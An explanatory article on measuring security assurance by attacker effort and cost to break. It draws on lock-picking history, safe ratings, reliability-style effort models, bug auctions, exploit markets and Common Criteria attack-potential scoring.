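# Measuring security assurance by attacker effort and cost to break

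## What it means to measure security by the effort of breaking it

Most locks, ciphers and computer programs can be broken by somebody with enough time, skill and money, so one way to measure a system's security is by how much of these a break-in would take. Attacker effort is the time, skill, information, access, equipment and computation an attacker needs to break a system. The cost to break is the least money for which someone could find and carry out a working attack. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed it as a measure for commercial software and defined it as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw. An owner can compare this cost with the value of what the system protects. Schechter reasoned that if nobody can break in for less than $1,000, the system is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who is after money.

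The safe trade has long measured security this way. Nobody in it expects a safe to be impenetrable. According to Blaze (2004), *Safecracking for the computer scientist*, models differ in how long they should take to open, what resources the opening needs and what evidence it leaves. A Class 5 filing cabinet, a security container approved by the US government, is rated to resist surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, for 20 man-hours; covert entry, which leaves traces that only an expert inspection might find, for 30 man-minutes; and forced entry, which is obvious, for 10 man-minutes (DoD Lock Program, *Security Filing Cabinets*). The longest of these times is 120 times the shortest. The attacker's tools also matter. In UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, the two higher attack levels for gun safes both last ten minutes but differ in the tools the technicians use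 and the size of the hole they must make.

In computing, a vulnerability is a flaw that allows a breach, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw. *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market* (Panton, 2013) distinguishes the two because not every vulnerability leads to an intrusion, though any of them might allow somebody to write an exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability, or an exploit for it, that the product's maker does not yet know about. An evaluator is the laboratory or team that attacks a system to judge its security. The evaluator hopes to produce assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system meets its security claims. Assurance can differ from actual security. A flawless program has no assurance if nobody has examined it, and testers can miss a weakness even in a lock they tested carefully.

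### Why years without a breach say so little

Engineers who measure reliability learn a lot from a record with no failures. Suppose a pump breaks down at random, on average once every three years. The chance that it runs for ten years without a breakdown is e^(−10/3), or about 4%, so an owner whose pump has lasted that long can be fairly sure that it fails less often than once every three years. The inference works because the pump is under constant strain, so every hour of running tests it.

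*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) tried to apply the methods of reliability to security. Reliability is measured over time, but a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach, however weak it is. The paper therefore replaced time with effort, which combines an attacker's money, elapsed time, experience and ability, and measured security by how much effort a system has withstood. Effort includes work the system's owner never sees, such as practice on a different machine. It also includes bribes, which take almost no time and whose chance of success depends on their size.

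Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, mentions having used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. One would expect this if the password were strong, but also if nobody had tried to guess it.

Joseph Bramah's London lock firm kept a padlock in its shop window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Linda Hall Library's *Alfred Charles Hobbs* (2021) dates the lock to 1790 and the Science Museum Group's *Bramah padlock and key* to 1801, so it went unpicked for about half a century or more. But *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) counts only one contestant before 1851, a mechanic who failed after a week's trial in 1817. The next was Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith in London for the Great Exhibition, who opened the lock in 51 hours of work spread over 16 days.

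Attackers choose where, when and how to attack. On 19 October 2025 thieves took jewels from the Apollo Gallery of the Louvre in a seven-minute raid, the museum's first theft since 1998 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Heist exposes deep security flaws at France’s top museum*. The museum had replaced the display cases in 2019 and, DW reported, still defended them after the raid as considerable progress. Their designers had mainly planned for an armed attacker already inside the building. The thieves came up from the street on a lift, carrying disc cutters meant for concrete. In ASIS International's *Louvre Speeds Up Security Upgrades After Heist*, the museum's director, Laurence des Cars, calls this "a method that had not been imagined at all", but adds that the cases held up remarkably well. The years without a theft gave no information about how well the cases would resist disc cutters,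 because nobody had attacked them that way.

### What a count of features or flaws leaves out

Schechter thought it futile for a buyer who distrusts the record to count a software product's security features instead. Vendors copy one another's features, and they all advertise their products as the most secure. This race may even lower security, because programmers spend their time adding poorly tested protections instead of strengthening what is already there. The database company Oracle promoted its products as "unbreakable", and people then reported new vulnerabilities in them.

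A security feature can mislead even when it has a specific number attached. The American testing company UL requires Group 2 locks, the most common kind on commercial safes, to have at least a million combinations, but Blaze calculates that far fewer are available in practice. The mechanism tolerates small dialling errors, so a dial with 100 marks may have only 40 distinct positions, which gives 64,000 three-number combinations. Limits on the last number reduce this to 51,200. Makers also advise customers to avoid combinations that do not look random. On a lock with the widest tolerance the standard allows, following that advice leaves 22,330 combinations, less than 2.5% of the advertised million. An expert may not need to search even these, because many such locks leak information about their internal state through the dial.

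Counting known flaws is not a reliable measure of security either. A system with no known flaws may be secure, or, as Herley points out, nobody may have found its flaws yet. A long list of flaws can mean only that many capable people have looked for them.

Development effort is a more respectable proxy. In the 1980s the US government's Orange Book graded computer systems by the safeguards built in during design and development. Littlewood and colleagues accepted that such work probably helps, but objected that a grade didn't show how a system would behave under attack, or even whether it was more secure than a system with a lower grade. Mathematical proof goes further than any grade but has a related limit. Researchers proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, let information in its storage flow only where the security policy allowed. The proof covered the software but assumed the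 processor was secure. Five years later, as *SoK* (2024) recounts, the discovery of Spectre, a leak in the processor, gave attackers a way to violate the proved property.

### Finding an attack, repeating it, buying it

People use "the cost of breaking" a system to mean three different quantities. The effort to find an attack is all the work up to the first success, including dead ends. The effort to repeat it is the work needed for one more break-in once the method is known. The price is what a buyer pays for a ready-made exploit.

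Hobbs's other lock-picking feat of 1851 shows how easily an onlooker can mistake the effort of repeating an attack for the effort of developing it. He opened the "detector" lock, made by the firm of Chubb, first in private and then before an audience. Most people credited him with picking it fairly within thirty minutes, though Chubb disputed this. The half hour leaves out the time he spent working on the lock in private. The gap is wider with electronic locks. *Cash, Drugs, and Guns* (Omo and Rowley, 2025) describes examining several families of SecuRam safe locks, finding a debugging port that gave access to all the software and data, and learning from it that the locks store their codes in the keypad on the outside of the safe. After that research, opening one takes seconds with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer.

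For an owner who is one of many customers, the effort to repeat an attack is often the figure that matters. Chosen Plaintext's *attack cost too low* (2015) gives an example of an attack that costs $1 million against one target and $1.01 million against two. An attacker who is already paying for the first target can add the second for $10,000, so a second target worth $100,000 is at risk even though the average cost is $505,000 per target. If every further target also cost $10,000, attacking twelve targets worth $100,000 each would be profitable. Schechter also notes, in a footnote, that the comparison of $1,000 with $100 holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

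An exploit's price need not match either kind of effort. Someone who finds a flaw by chance in an afternoon can charge whatever buyers will pay, while someone who sells the same exploit to twenty customers can charge each of them less than it cost to find. A sale also changes the cost of breaking in, because the buyer no longer has to find the flaw. Publishing a flaw has this effect too, so a lock takes less effort to break after a conference talk explains how, even though the lock itself has not changed.

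### What a successful attack proves and a failed one does not

The cost to break a system, C\*, is the minimum over every attacker and every method. If anyone breaks the system at a cost of C, then C\* ≤ C, and later failures by other attackers don't change that. If an attacker spends E and fails, it follows only that this attacker would have needed more than E using this method. Another attacker may know a cheaper method, so C\* may be far below E.

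Several people had tried and failed to pick Chubb's detector lock before Hobbs arrived. Churchill records a convict who tried for several weeks in 1824 and a challenger who tried for about seven hours in 1832. Anyone who treated those attempts as lower bounds would have concluded that the lock could withstand weeks of skilled work, but Hobbs opened it in half an hour in 1851. Herley states the general rule that observation can show that something is insecure but never that it is secure. A rating in minutes is at least better than the word "secure", since a single faster opening proves the rating wrong.

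A safe of class TL-15 makes a good worked case. The safe maker American Security's *A TL Rated Safe Guide* describes the test: two skilled testers, who have the manufacturer's drawings, attack the door for 15 minutes, and the clock runs only while their tools are at work. The safe passes if they have neither opened the door nor made a hole of six square inches. A pass is therefore a failed attack, with E equal to half an hour of expert labour plus equipment. Several cheaper ways in may remain:

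- Under the standard's scope, as UL (2009) set it out, testers of a TL-15 safe attack only the door and front face. A thief who can get at the back is outside the test, and a buyer who worries about that needs class TL-15X6, which covers the body as well.
- A tool or technique that nobody knew at the time of the test may cut the minutes sharply, which is why Blaze denies that such ratings are lower bounds in the strict sense.
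- The lock may be weaker than the steel. Blaze found that formidable safes often carry locks that a practised hand can open without leaving evidence, and some of the locks that Omo and Rowley opened in seconds had UL certificates as high-security models.

Cryptographers face the same temptation because they can estimate how many computing steps breaking a cipher should take. *Afterword by Matt Blaze*, written for a cryptography textbook, warns readers against treating that estimate as the strength of a whole system, because attackers may instead exploit a software bug or use blackmail.

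The upper bound also needs qualifying. Schechter's definition concerns expected cost, and a burglar who guesses the right combination on the third try has not shown that the next burglar can expect to do the same. The bound depends on the conditions of the attack as well. The committee that oversaw Hobbs's work on the Bramah lock paid the 200 guineas unhappily, arguing that no burglar could have used such specialised methods. Blaze makes a similar point about safe-testing laboratories, where conditions favour the attacker so much that a government container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may take an hour or longer to open in the field. Finally, the bound applies only to the system as it was when it was broken, because once the maker repairs the flaw, an attacker has to find another.

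Failed attempts to break a system are still some evidence that it is secure, and stronger evidence when many able people have tried many different approaches. Schechter hoped to get a true lower bound on the cost of finding a flaw by offering a standing reward for each new vulnerability and repairing every one reported. The reasoning is that once reports stop, nobody can find a flaw for less than the reward, because anyone who could would have collected it. This works only if enough capable people know about the reward and care about it. For example, only one person took up Bramah's 200-guinea challenge in the decades before Hobbs.

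Researchers estimate the effort or cost of breaking a system in several ways. Theorists treat effort as a random quantity, or cost to break as a market price. Under the Common Criteria, the international standard for certifying security products, experts score the effort an attack needs, and later breaks of certified products test those scores. Experimenters recruit attackers and time them. Exploit brokers, who buy zero-days and resell them mostly to governments, publish what they will pay, and software makers' bug bounty programs provide data on how quickly outsiders find new flaws. Cryptographers extrapolate from the largest completed computations to estimate the effort of breaking keys that nobody has broken. The newest evidence comes from tests with AI, in which the AI system is sometimes the attacker and sometimes the target.

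## Theory: effort as a random variable and cost to break as a price

Two equally skilled attackers who set out to break the same system will rarely spend the same effort, if only because one of them happens to try the right idea first. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treated the effort up to the next breach as a random quantity, E. A reliability engineer plots the chance that a pump is still running after t hours. They proposed plotting the chance that a system is still unbroken after attackers have spent an amount of effort e on it:

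R(e) = P(E > e)

The area under this curve is the mean effort to breach. The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given no breach so far. E counts effort only up to the first breach through a given flaw, because later breaches through the same flaw may take almost no effort and tend to come in clusters.

### What 300 fruitless hours are worth

The simplest case is the exponential distribution, in which the hazard rate stays constant regardless of the effort already spent. The probability that a system survives effort e is then R(e) = exp(−e/m), where m is the mean effort to break it. A system with a mean of 200 expert-hours has a probability of exp(−0.5), or 0.61, of surviving 100 hours of attack, and only 0.37 of surviving 200, because a few very long attacks pull the mean up. Half of all attacks would succeed within 139 hours.

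To forecast security in years, an owner also has to know how fast attackers spend effort. If they spend 50 expert-hours a year, they will spend 500 in ten years, and the chance that the system remains unbroken is about 8%. Littlewood and colleagues dealt only with the first step, from effort to breach, because they saw resistance to a given effort as a property of the system and the rate of effort as a property of its surroundings.

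In practice nobody knows the mean, m. Suppose testers spend 300 hours on a system and find nothing. The probability of that result is exp(−300/m), which is 5% when m = 300/ln 20, or about 100 hours. Any smaller mean would make the probability less than 5%, so 100 hours is the 95% lower confidence bound. To claim a mean of at least 200 hours with the same confidence, the testers would need to spend about 600 hours without finding anything. For 10,000 hours they would need about 30,000, or roughly fifteen years of one person's full-time work.

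Littlewood and colleagues preferred to interpret such probabilities as degrees of belief, but that interpretation is no more reassuring. Someone who initially thought every hazard rate equally likely should, after 300 hours of unsuccessful attack, give the system only a 50% chance of surviving another 300.

### Why a new idea breaks the bound

This arithmetic holds only if the hazard rate is constant, one expert-hour is as good as another, and future attackers work much as the testers did. A constant rate is defensible for ordinary software failures because a program processes a long stream of inputs, each with a small chance of triggering a failure, and that chance depends little on what came before.

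Attackers choose their inputs, and a sensible attacker tries the most promising ideas first, so the hazard rate falls as the ideas run out. If a team exhausted its ideas after 50 hours and spent the other 250 on variations of them, the test counts as about 50 hours and the bound drops from 100 hours to 17. Learning raises the hazard rate. Someone guessing among n passwords without repeats has a 1 in n chance on the first guess, but after k failures the chance on the next guess is 1 in n − k. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might cancel, making the exponential a tolerable approximation, but they had no data to settle it. In 1995 Littlewood and colleagues reported two experiments on how to measure effort and reward.

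Attackers also differ from one another. If they were independent and alike, only their total effort would matter, and one expert working for 300 hours would be equivalent to 300 people working for an hour each. The paper questions this equivalence because the 300 may all try the same obvious things, while the lone expert has time to understand the system. However, a constant hazard rate is easier to justify when an owner faces many attackers in succession, most of whom soon give up, than when the owner faces a single persistent attacker.

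An attack the testers have not thought of undermines the bound more than any of these problems. An engineer can in principle list every input a program might receive, but it is not clear that anyone could list every attack, since the attacker's role is sometimes "to invent that which has not been thought of". Suppose a method takes ten hours on average and none of the testers has thought of it. They will find nothing in 300 hours or in 3,000, yet the longer test would raise the calculated bound to 1,000 hours. The mean effort to breach is ten hours for the first person who has the idea, but for people who never will, R(e) may level off above zero, which would make their mean infinite.

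Rewards determine who attacks and how long they persist, so a mean measured with salaried testers may not apply to thieves. Even a failed attack can earn money, since an attacker who has ruled out most of the possible passwords can sell the list. The attacker's gain may also differ from the owner's loss.

### Letting a price do the measuring

Measuring effort in money avoids some of these difficulties. Each searcher privately decides whether a reward is worth the work, so nobody has to decide how many novice-hours equal one expert-hour. Software buyers could use the resulting figure. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) describes a market in which some vendors cannot judge the security of their own products, so customers see no point in paying extra for protection and vendors have little incentive to spend money on it.

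Schechter's standing reward for new flaws is meant to set a lower bound on the cost to break, and buying an exploit sets an upper bound. If a tester will sell a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break is at most $5,000. A firm could advertise that nobody has claimed its own reward of, say, $10,000, and that it bought a way into a rival's product for half as much. It doesn't need the rival's permission. Schechter would have a trusted third party confirm the purchase and keep the flaw secret, since otherwise the rival would fix it at the firm's expense. The drawback is that the rival's customers keep running software with a flaw that somebody has already found and sold.

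A reward set too high from the start would overpay for many easy flaws, so Schechter proposed starting low and raising it over time. Suppose Alice could find the next flaw with $2,000 of work and Bob with $3,000. Alice would like to wait for more money, but Bob will step in once the reward passes $3,000, so she has to claim it before then, at a price between their two costs. But if only Alice can find the flaw, she can wait as long as she likes, and the unclaimed reward will climb well past the true cost to break.

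### The bug auction and its problems

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised this scheme as a reverse Dutch auction, in which the price rises until a seller accepts it rather than falling until a buyer does. In his invented example, a company sets the reward at $100, raises it by $1 an hour (a rate inferred from his figures) and returns it to $100 after each report. Ten hours in, a tester reports a minor fault worth a tenth of the current reward and collects $11. After two months, the reward has gone unclaimed for 14 days and stands at $436, so the company releases the product with a new starting reward of $250, for security flaws only. When the reward later reaches $1,018 after 32 days unclaimed, the company sends out press releases.

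He preferred this format because an offer is always open. Sealed bids need deadlines, and an auction with competing bids needs a pause after each one, during which a tester might sell the flaw to somebody else.

The $1,018 depends on time instead of effort, a weakness that Littlewood and colleagues would have recognised. The reward grows by $24 a day whether or not anybody is looking for flaws. Attracting testers is therefore essential, and Ozment argued that one more bidder can be worth more than fine-tuning the auction's rules. Testers have to learn the product before they can find anything, and they bear the cost of searching even if somebody else wins. A tester who needs $5,000 of work to find a flaw and expects three equally good rivals has a one in four chance of being first, and so will stay out until the reward passes $20,000. A criminal could hire the same tester privately for about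 $5,000. A reward of $15,000 can therefore go unclaimed even when the cost to break is only about $5,000.

As remedies, he proposed high rewards in the first rounds, public credit for finders, and a commitment to keep the auction going for a minimum period or until testers had claimed a minimum sum. A trusted third party would hold the money.

Cheating is harder to prevent by design. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward and then sell the flaw to criminals, who can use it until the repair comes out. Ozment would withhold part of the reward if anyone exploited the flaw in the meantime, but that deters only testers who would get less than that amount from a resale. One of the company's engineers could plant flaws for an outside partner to report. The company itself could use a front man to report a planted flaw and so reset a reward that had grown too expensive, though this would damage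 its reputation for security. Planted flaws push the price below the real cost of finding flaws. Ozment wanted the exact number of testers kept secret because they could agree to hold out for more, which would push the price above that cost.

The scheme can also be expensive. If the reward starts at R₀ and rises at a rate r for a time t, and testers report v flaws, the company pays at most rt + vR₀. In the invented example, a year with 40 reports would cost no more than $18,760. A company that advertises a constant reward of $20,000 would pay $800,000 for the same 40 reports. The reports may well arrive together, because customers use a new product in settings the testers never tried. The company would also start paying for reports that volunteers used to send in free. Panton was more optimistic overall, arguing from the history of Adobe Acrobat that finding a quarter of a product's flaws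 early could cut the lifetime cost of dealing with flaws by more than a quarter.

The mechanism depends on some flaws being easier to find than others, so that different testers tend to find the same ones. Ozment acknowledged that this assumption was disputed. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had assumed that flaws are scattered at random. If he was right, a tester who finds a flaw has little reason to fear that another tester will find it too, and so has an incentive to wait for the reward to rise before reporting it.

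### Other things a market could trade

Prices can also come from arrangements other than rewards. In a conference talk, *Vulnerability markets*, Rainer Böhme called the existing trade in information about flaws "neither structured nor liquid". Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) reports his comparison of five arrangements: fixed-reward challenges, bug auctions, brokers, exploit derivatives and insurance against cyber-attacks. The brokers buy reports and circulate them to subscribers for annual fees of more than ten times what a report costs.

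An exploit derivative is a bet that investors can trade. For instance, a contract might pay $100 if somebody publishes an exploit for a given program by the end of the year, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $8, that price implies a chance of about 8%, and it moves as news comes in. Böhme judged both derivatives and insurance acceptable. He rated derivatives higher for timeliness and insurance lower for its presumably high transaction costs, but he offered the assessment only as a starting point for discussion.

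Neither price is a cost to break. The 8% depends on both how hard the program is to attack and how many people will try, which the reliability approach treats as separate questions. An insurance premium also depends on the size of the loss.

An actual sale price is a better measure of the cost to break, but it still needs careful interpretation. Financial Cryptography quotes Alexander Gostev of the security firm Kaspersky as saying that in December 2005 Russian groups charged $4,000 for an exploit of a flaw in how Windows displays certain images. That price is a sound upper limit, since anyone with $4,000 could then break into many Windows machines. But two or three groups were selling the same exploit, so the price does not show what it cost to find the flaw.

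### How large the cost has to be

To deter a thief, the cost to break must exceed what the thief expects to gain. For software that many organisations install, no single owner can work out this gain from their own assets. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, modelled a thief who uses one exploit on victim after victim until somebody discovers how it works and the maker repairs the flaw. Suppose that there are plenty of similar targets, and that for each theft:

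- p is the chance of success and ℓ the loot;
- q is the chance of conviction and F the punishment, expressed in money;
- d is the chance that the theft exposes the exploit and so ends its usefulness.

Each theft is worth pℓ − qF on average, and the exploit lasts for an average of 1/d thefts. Its value to the thief is therefore

V = (pℓ − qF)/d

If an attacker can steal $50,000 from each victim, and each attempt has an 80% chance of success, a 2% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $500,000, and a 10% chance of exposing the exploit, then an attempt is worth $30,000 on average ($40,000 in expected loot minus $10,000 in expected punishment). The exploit lasts ten attempts on average, so it is worth $300,000. The cost to break must exceed $300,000 to deter the attacker, even though no victim can lose more than $50,000.

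Under the formula, doubling the chance of exposure halves the exploit's value, even if the police never catch anyone. Schechter and Smith concluded that victims should share what they learn about attacks, and that an organisation known for doing so is a less attractive target. They also expected custom-built detection tools to work better than packaged ones, because a thief can buy a packaged tool and test attacks against it.

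Some thieves attack many victims at once, before a repair can spread. Schechter and Smith assumed that such a thief loses all the loot if any one of the break-ins leads to capture. If each additional victim adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk and yields $1,000, the best plan is to attack about 500 victims, for an even chance of keeping $500,000. The exploit is then worth about $250,000 on average. A larger attack is worthwhile when all the victims rely on the same packaged defence, because a method that got past it once will probably get past it again, so each additional victim adds much less risk.

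### How much a rational attacker will spend

These formulas put a value on an exploit that a thief already has. An attacker who still has to find one must decide how much to gamble on the search. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, adapted a Cold War model of weapons deployment to this decision. Their attacker makes y independent attempts, each of which costs c and succeeds with probability s, in pursuit of a prize G. The expected profit is

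G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability s, the number needed for a breach follows the discrete version of the exponential distribution. The result can therefore be restated in terms of the mean effort to breach, m, which is close to 1/s when s is small. If the average cost of a breach, cm, is at least as large as the prize, G, the attacker does best not to attack, which is the deterrence condition. If cm is less than G, the most profitable effort is m × ln(G/cm). For any system, this effort is at most 1/e (about 37%, with e ≈ 2.718) of G/c, the effort that would use up the whole prize.

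For a prize of $100,000 and experts who cost $100 an hour, G/c is 1,000 hours, and the formula gives these figures:

| Mean effort to breach | Most profitable effort | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 150 hours | 95% |
| 200 hours | 322 hours | 80% |
| 368 hours | 368 hours | 63% |
| 800 hours | 179 hours | 20% |
| 1,000 hours or more | none | 0% |

Strengthening a weak system at first attracts more attacking effort, a stage Ebel and Mitra compare to an arms race. The attacker's effort falls only when the mean passes 368 hours, and it stops at 1,000. An owner who sees little attacking effort therefore cannot tell from that alone whether the system is very weak or very strong. The owner's best policy can also change abruptly. Depending on how vulnerable the system was initially, it may be to spend enough to deter attacks entirely, to spend a moderate amount, or to spend nothing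 and accept the risk.

The 37% limit holds only for an attacker who pays for all the attempts in advance, and many attackers can instead stop as soon as they get in. If every hour offers the same chance of success, an attacker who finds the first hour worth paying for will find every later hour worth it too, and will continue until the system breaks. The average cost is then cm, which can be as much as the whole prize, and an unlucky attacker will spend more than the prize. The deterrence condition is the same for both kinds of attacker, but it requires them to have a fair idea of m, because someone who wrongly believes a system is weak will attack it anyway.

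Ebel and Mitra assume that attackers are rational, care only about average outcomes and want money. Schechter and Smith discuss several attackers who aren't outside thieves. An insider usually commits one crime against one employer, so comparing the cost with the loot is enough, but the insider's access makes that cost far lower than an outsider's. A competitor profits from the damage as well as from anything stolen, and may look for weaknesses specific to one firm's set-up that no thief would bother to find. Terrorists value the damage itself and are likely to believe they have less to lose if caught.

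Governments may want something that has no market price, and they have large budgets. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*, whoever was behind Stuxnet, the 2010 malware attack on Iran's nuclear fuel enrichment system, used four zero-days on that one target. Dark Reading's *Hacking The Zero-Day Vulnerability Market* (2013) puts the US National Security Agency's budget for buying exploits that year at $25 million. An owner who expects such an attacker has to compare the cost to break with the attacker's budget rather than with the resale value of the data.

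## Scoring an attack: the Common Criteria attack-potential ratings

Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer specifies an attacker in advance, and a laboratory checks whether the product withstands that attacker. This is done because a laboratory testing a bank card, for example, cannot work out what every thief and government would be willing to spend on breaking it. The manufacturer specifies the attacker in the security target, the document that states its claims about the product's security. A class of products, such as passports or payment terminals, may also have a protection profile, a reusable set of requirements that many security targets can adopt.

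Under the Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a security target can describe the attacker by one of four grades of attack potential (Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High) or by a list of the attacker's means, such as experts in the technology who have specialised equipment. A draft European standard for smart-card platforms, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), addresses attackers with significant resources and skills, and rates their attack potential as Moderate or High. A writer who is unsure which grade to choose can score every attack the product must withstand and take the highest result.

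Motivation gets no separate points because, according to the methodology, nobody can derive the chance of an attack from the attacker's motivation except at the extremes, and the value of what the product protects is subjective. The thief's expected gain, which is central to Schechter and Smith's model, therefore matters only when the author chooses the grade.

### Five levels and the pass rule

The evaluators' search for ways to break the product is called vulnerability analysis, or AVA_VAN in the standard's notation, and it comes in five levels. Evaluators score each working attack in points, by a method explained below, and compare the score with a threshold:

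| Level | Attacker the product must resist | Lowest score a working attack may have | EU assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | 10 | substantial |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 | substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 | high |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 | high |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 | high |

At AVA_VAN.4, a product fails if the evaluators find a working attack that needs less than High attack potential (a score below 20). An attack that scores 20 or more does not prevent certification. The evaluators record it as a residual vulnerability, a known weakness that the assumed attacker cannot exploit in the product's intended surroundings. A certified product can therefore have flaws that its evaluators know how to exploit. In the methodology's own example, a manufacturer aims for AVA_VAN.5, but the evaluators find an attack worth 21 points, so the product fails because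 it resists only a Moderate attacker.

The attack with the lowest rating decides the result, as it should if the cost to break is a minimum over all methods. But the laboratory can rate only the attacks it finds, and the AVA_VAN levels differ in how thoroughly evaluators must search. At AVA_VAN.1 and 2, they need to know the flaws reported in public bulletins and mailing lists. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they must also search conference papers and university theses. At AVA_VAN.3, they follow up anything in the design that concerns them, such as an unusually complicated interface. At AVA_VAN.4 and 5, they work through all the design evidence according to a plan.

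Under *Scheme Note 22* (2020), guidance from the Swedish certification body CSEC, evaluators need to report residual vulnerabilities only one grade above the attacker they are testing for. At AVA_VAN.2, that means attacks needing Enhanced-Basic potential, so a report may list no Moderate attacks only because nobody looked for any. CSEC also wants evaluators to search public vulnerability databases again if more than 30 days pass between the vulnerability analysis and the final report.

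The last column of the table comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the EU's Common Criteria scheme. It gives the word "high" a second meaning. A product certified as "high" at AVA_VAN.3 has to resist only an Enhanced-Basic attacker, so a working attack worth 14 points would not stop it from passing. Buyers can tell the difference from the label, which must also show the AVA_VAN level. Levels 4 and 5 are mostly for smart cards and hardware with security boxes (protective casings, as in payment terminals). Other products need a listed protection profile or an exceptional approval.

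An EU certificate normally lasts five years at most, and it covers only products identical to the one the laboratory tested. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), repairing an exploitable vulnerability counts as a major change and requires a new evaluation. An unchanged product may also need re-assessment if the threats change, and if it fails, the certification body withdraws the certificate.

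### Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment

The Common Criteria methodology scores an attack on five factors and adds the points:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to two weeks 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; anything longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
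| Knowledge of the product | public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means the attack needs Basic potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more "beyond High".

*Elapsed time* is the total time an attacker takes to identify a possible flaw, develop a method and carry out the attack. It therefore combines the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it in a single figure.

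*Expertise* is general skill. A proficient person knows how products of this type behave, while an expert understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and the techniques for devising new attacks. Evaluators give the 8 points for multiple experts only if the attack needs experts in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and physical hardware manipulation. A team of several proficient people still counts as proficient.

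*Knowledge* is what the attacker has to know about this particular product. The developer shares restricted information with other firms under a non-disclosure agreement, keeps sensitive information within specific teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals.

*Window of opportunity* covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies, "moderate" means less than a month and fewer than a hundred, and "difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies. If the attack takes longer than the time available, such as two weeks when the key changes every week, evaluators treat it as impossible and give it no score.

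*Equipment* is standard if anyone can easily get it, like a debugger or a script from the internet. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. The methodology's examples include tools for analysing power consumption and hundreds of PCs linked over the internet. Bespoke equipment is specially made, restricted in distribution or very expensive.

Adding the points sets an exchange rate between different kinds of effort. Schechter left this rate to a market, but here a committee chose the numbers. An expert's skill adds 6 points, the same as extending an attack from one month to three. After six months, extra time adds no points, so a seven-month attack and a seven-year attack both get 19 points for time, and an attack that needs only time can never score higher. A product open to such an attack fails at AVA_VAN.4 however long the attack takes, unless the evaluators decide that the attacker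 would not have the opportunity to carry it out.

The methodology states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Evaluators can choose a number between two entries when a case falls near a boundary. The factors also overlap, since a better tool or a more skilled attacker can save time.

### Two software examples

Suppose a firewall has a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit. An expert needs up to a month to find it and write an exploit, using public information and an ordinary computer. The time adds 4 points and the expertise adds 6. Knowledge and equipment add none. Window of opportunity also adds none, because the attacker can practise on a private copy and reach the real firewall at any time. The total is 10, so the attack needs Enhanced-Basic potential. The firewall can pass at AVA_VAN.1 or 2, with the flaw recorded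 as a residual vulnerability, but it fails at every higher level.

Small changes to the story alter the result:

| Change to the firewall attack | Total | Highest level the firewall can pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Two weeks are enough | 8 | none |
| A proficient person can do it | 7 | none |
| It takes three months | 16 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| It also requires critical information | 21 | AVA_VAN.4 |

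This firewall's certification depends on whether the evaluators think a hypothetical expert would need two weeks or a month to carry out the attack.

The last row shows how much secrecy counts. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, describe a real case from their Polish laboratory, which evaluated software that authorises electronic signatures on a remote server. The product had to meet AVA_VAN.5. They found no generally recognised catalogue of attacks on software, so the laboratory had to devise its own tests and then show that they were demanding enough. In one of them, a fake program sent requests to the product through its message queue. Using point values from CSPN, a scheme for software products, they scored the test at 29:

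- 7 for taking more than a month
- 8 for multiple experts
- 11 for critical knowledge, because the testers had studied the source code
- 1 for easy access
- 2 for specialised software

Without the 11 points for the source code, the total is 18, well short of the 25 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. An attacker who had never seen the code might need more time, but the time score in the general table can rise by at most 12 points, from 7 to 19. If the code leaked, the attack would lose the 11 points immediately, even though the product had not changed.

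The methodology's worked example is at the other end of the scale. Users log in at a terminal with a code of four to six digits, and the system rejects codes with repeated digits or with runs such as 7654. Evaluators have to assume the worst case, a four-digit code. There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 such codes without repeats, and removing the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets after five minutes, so a careful attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 guesses, which take about 42 hours. The attack gets one point because a layman can do it within days.

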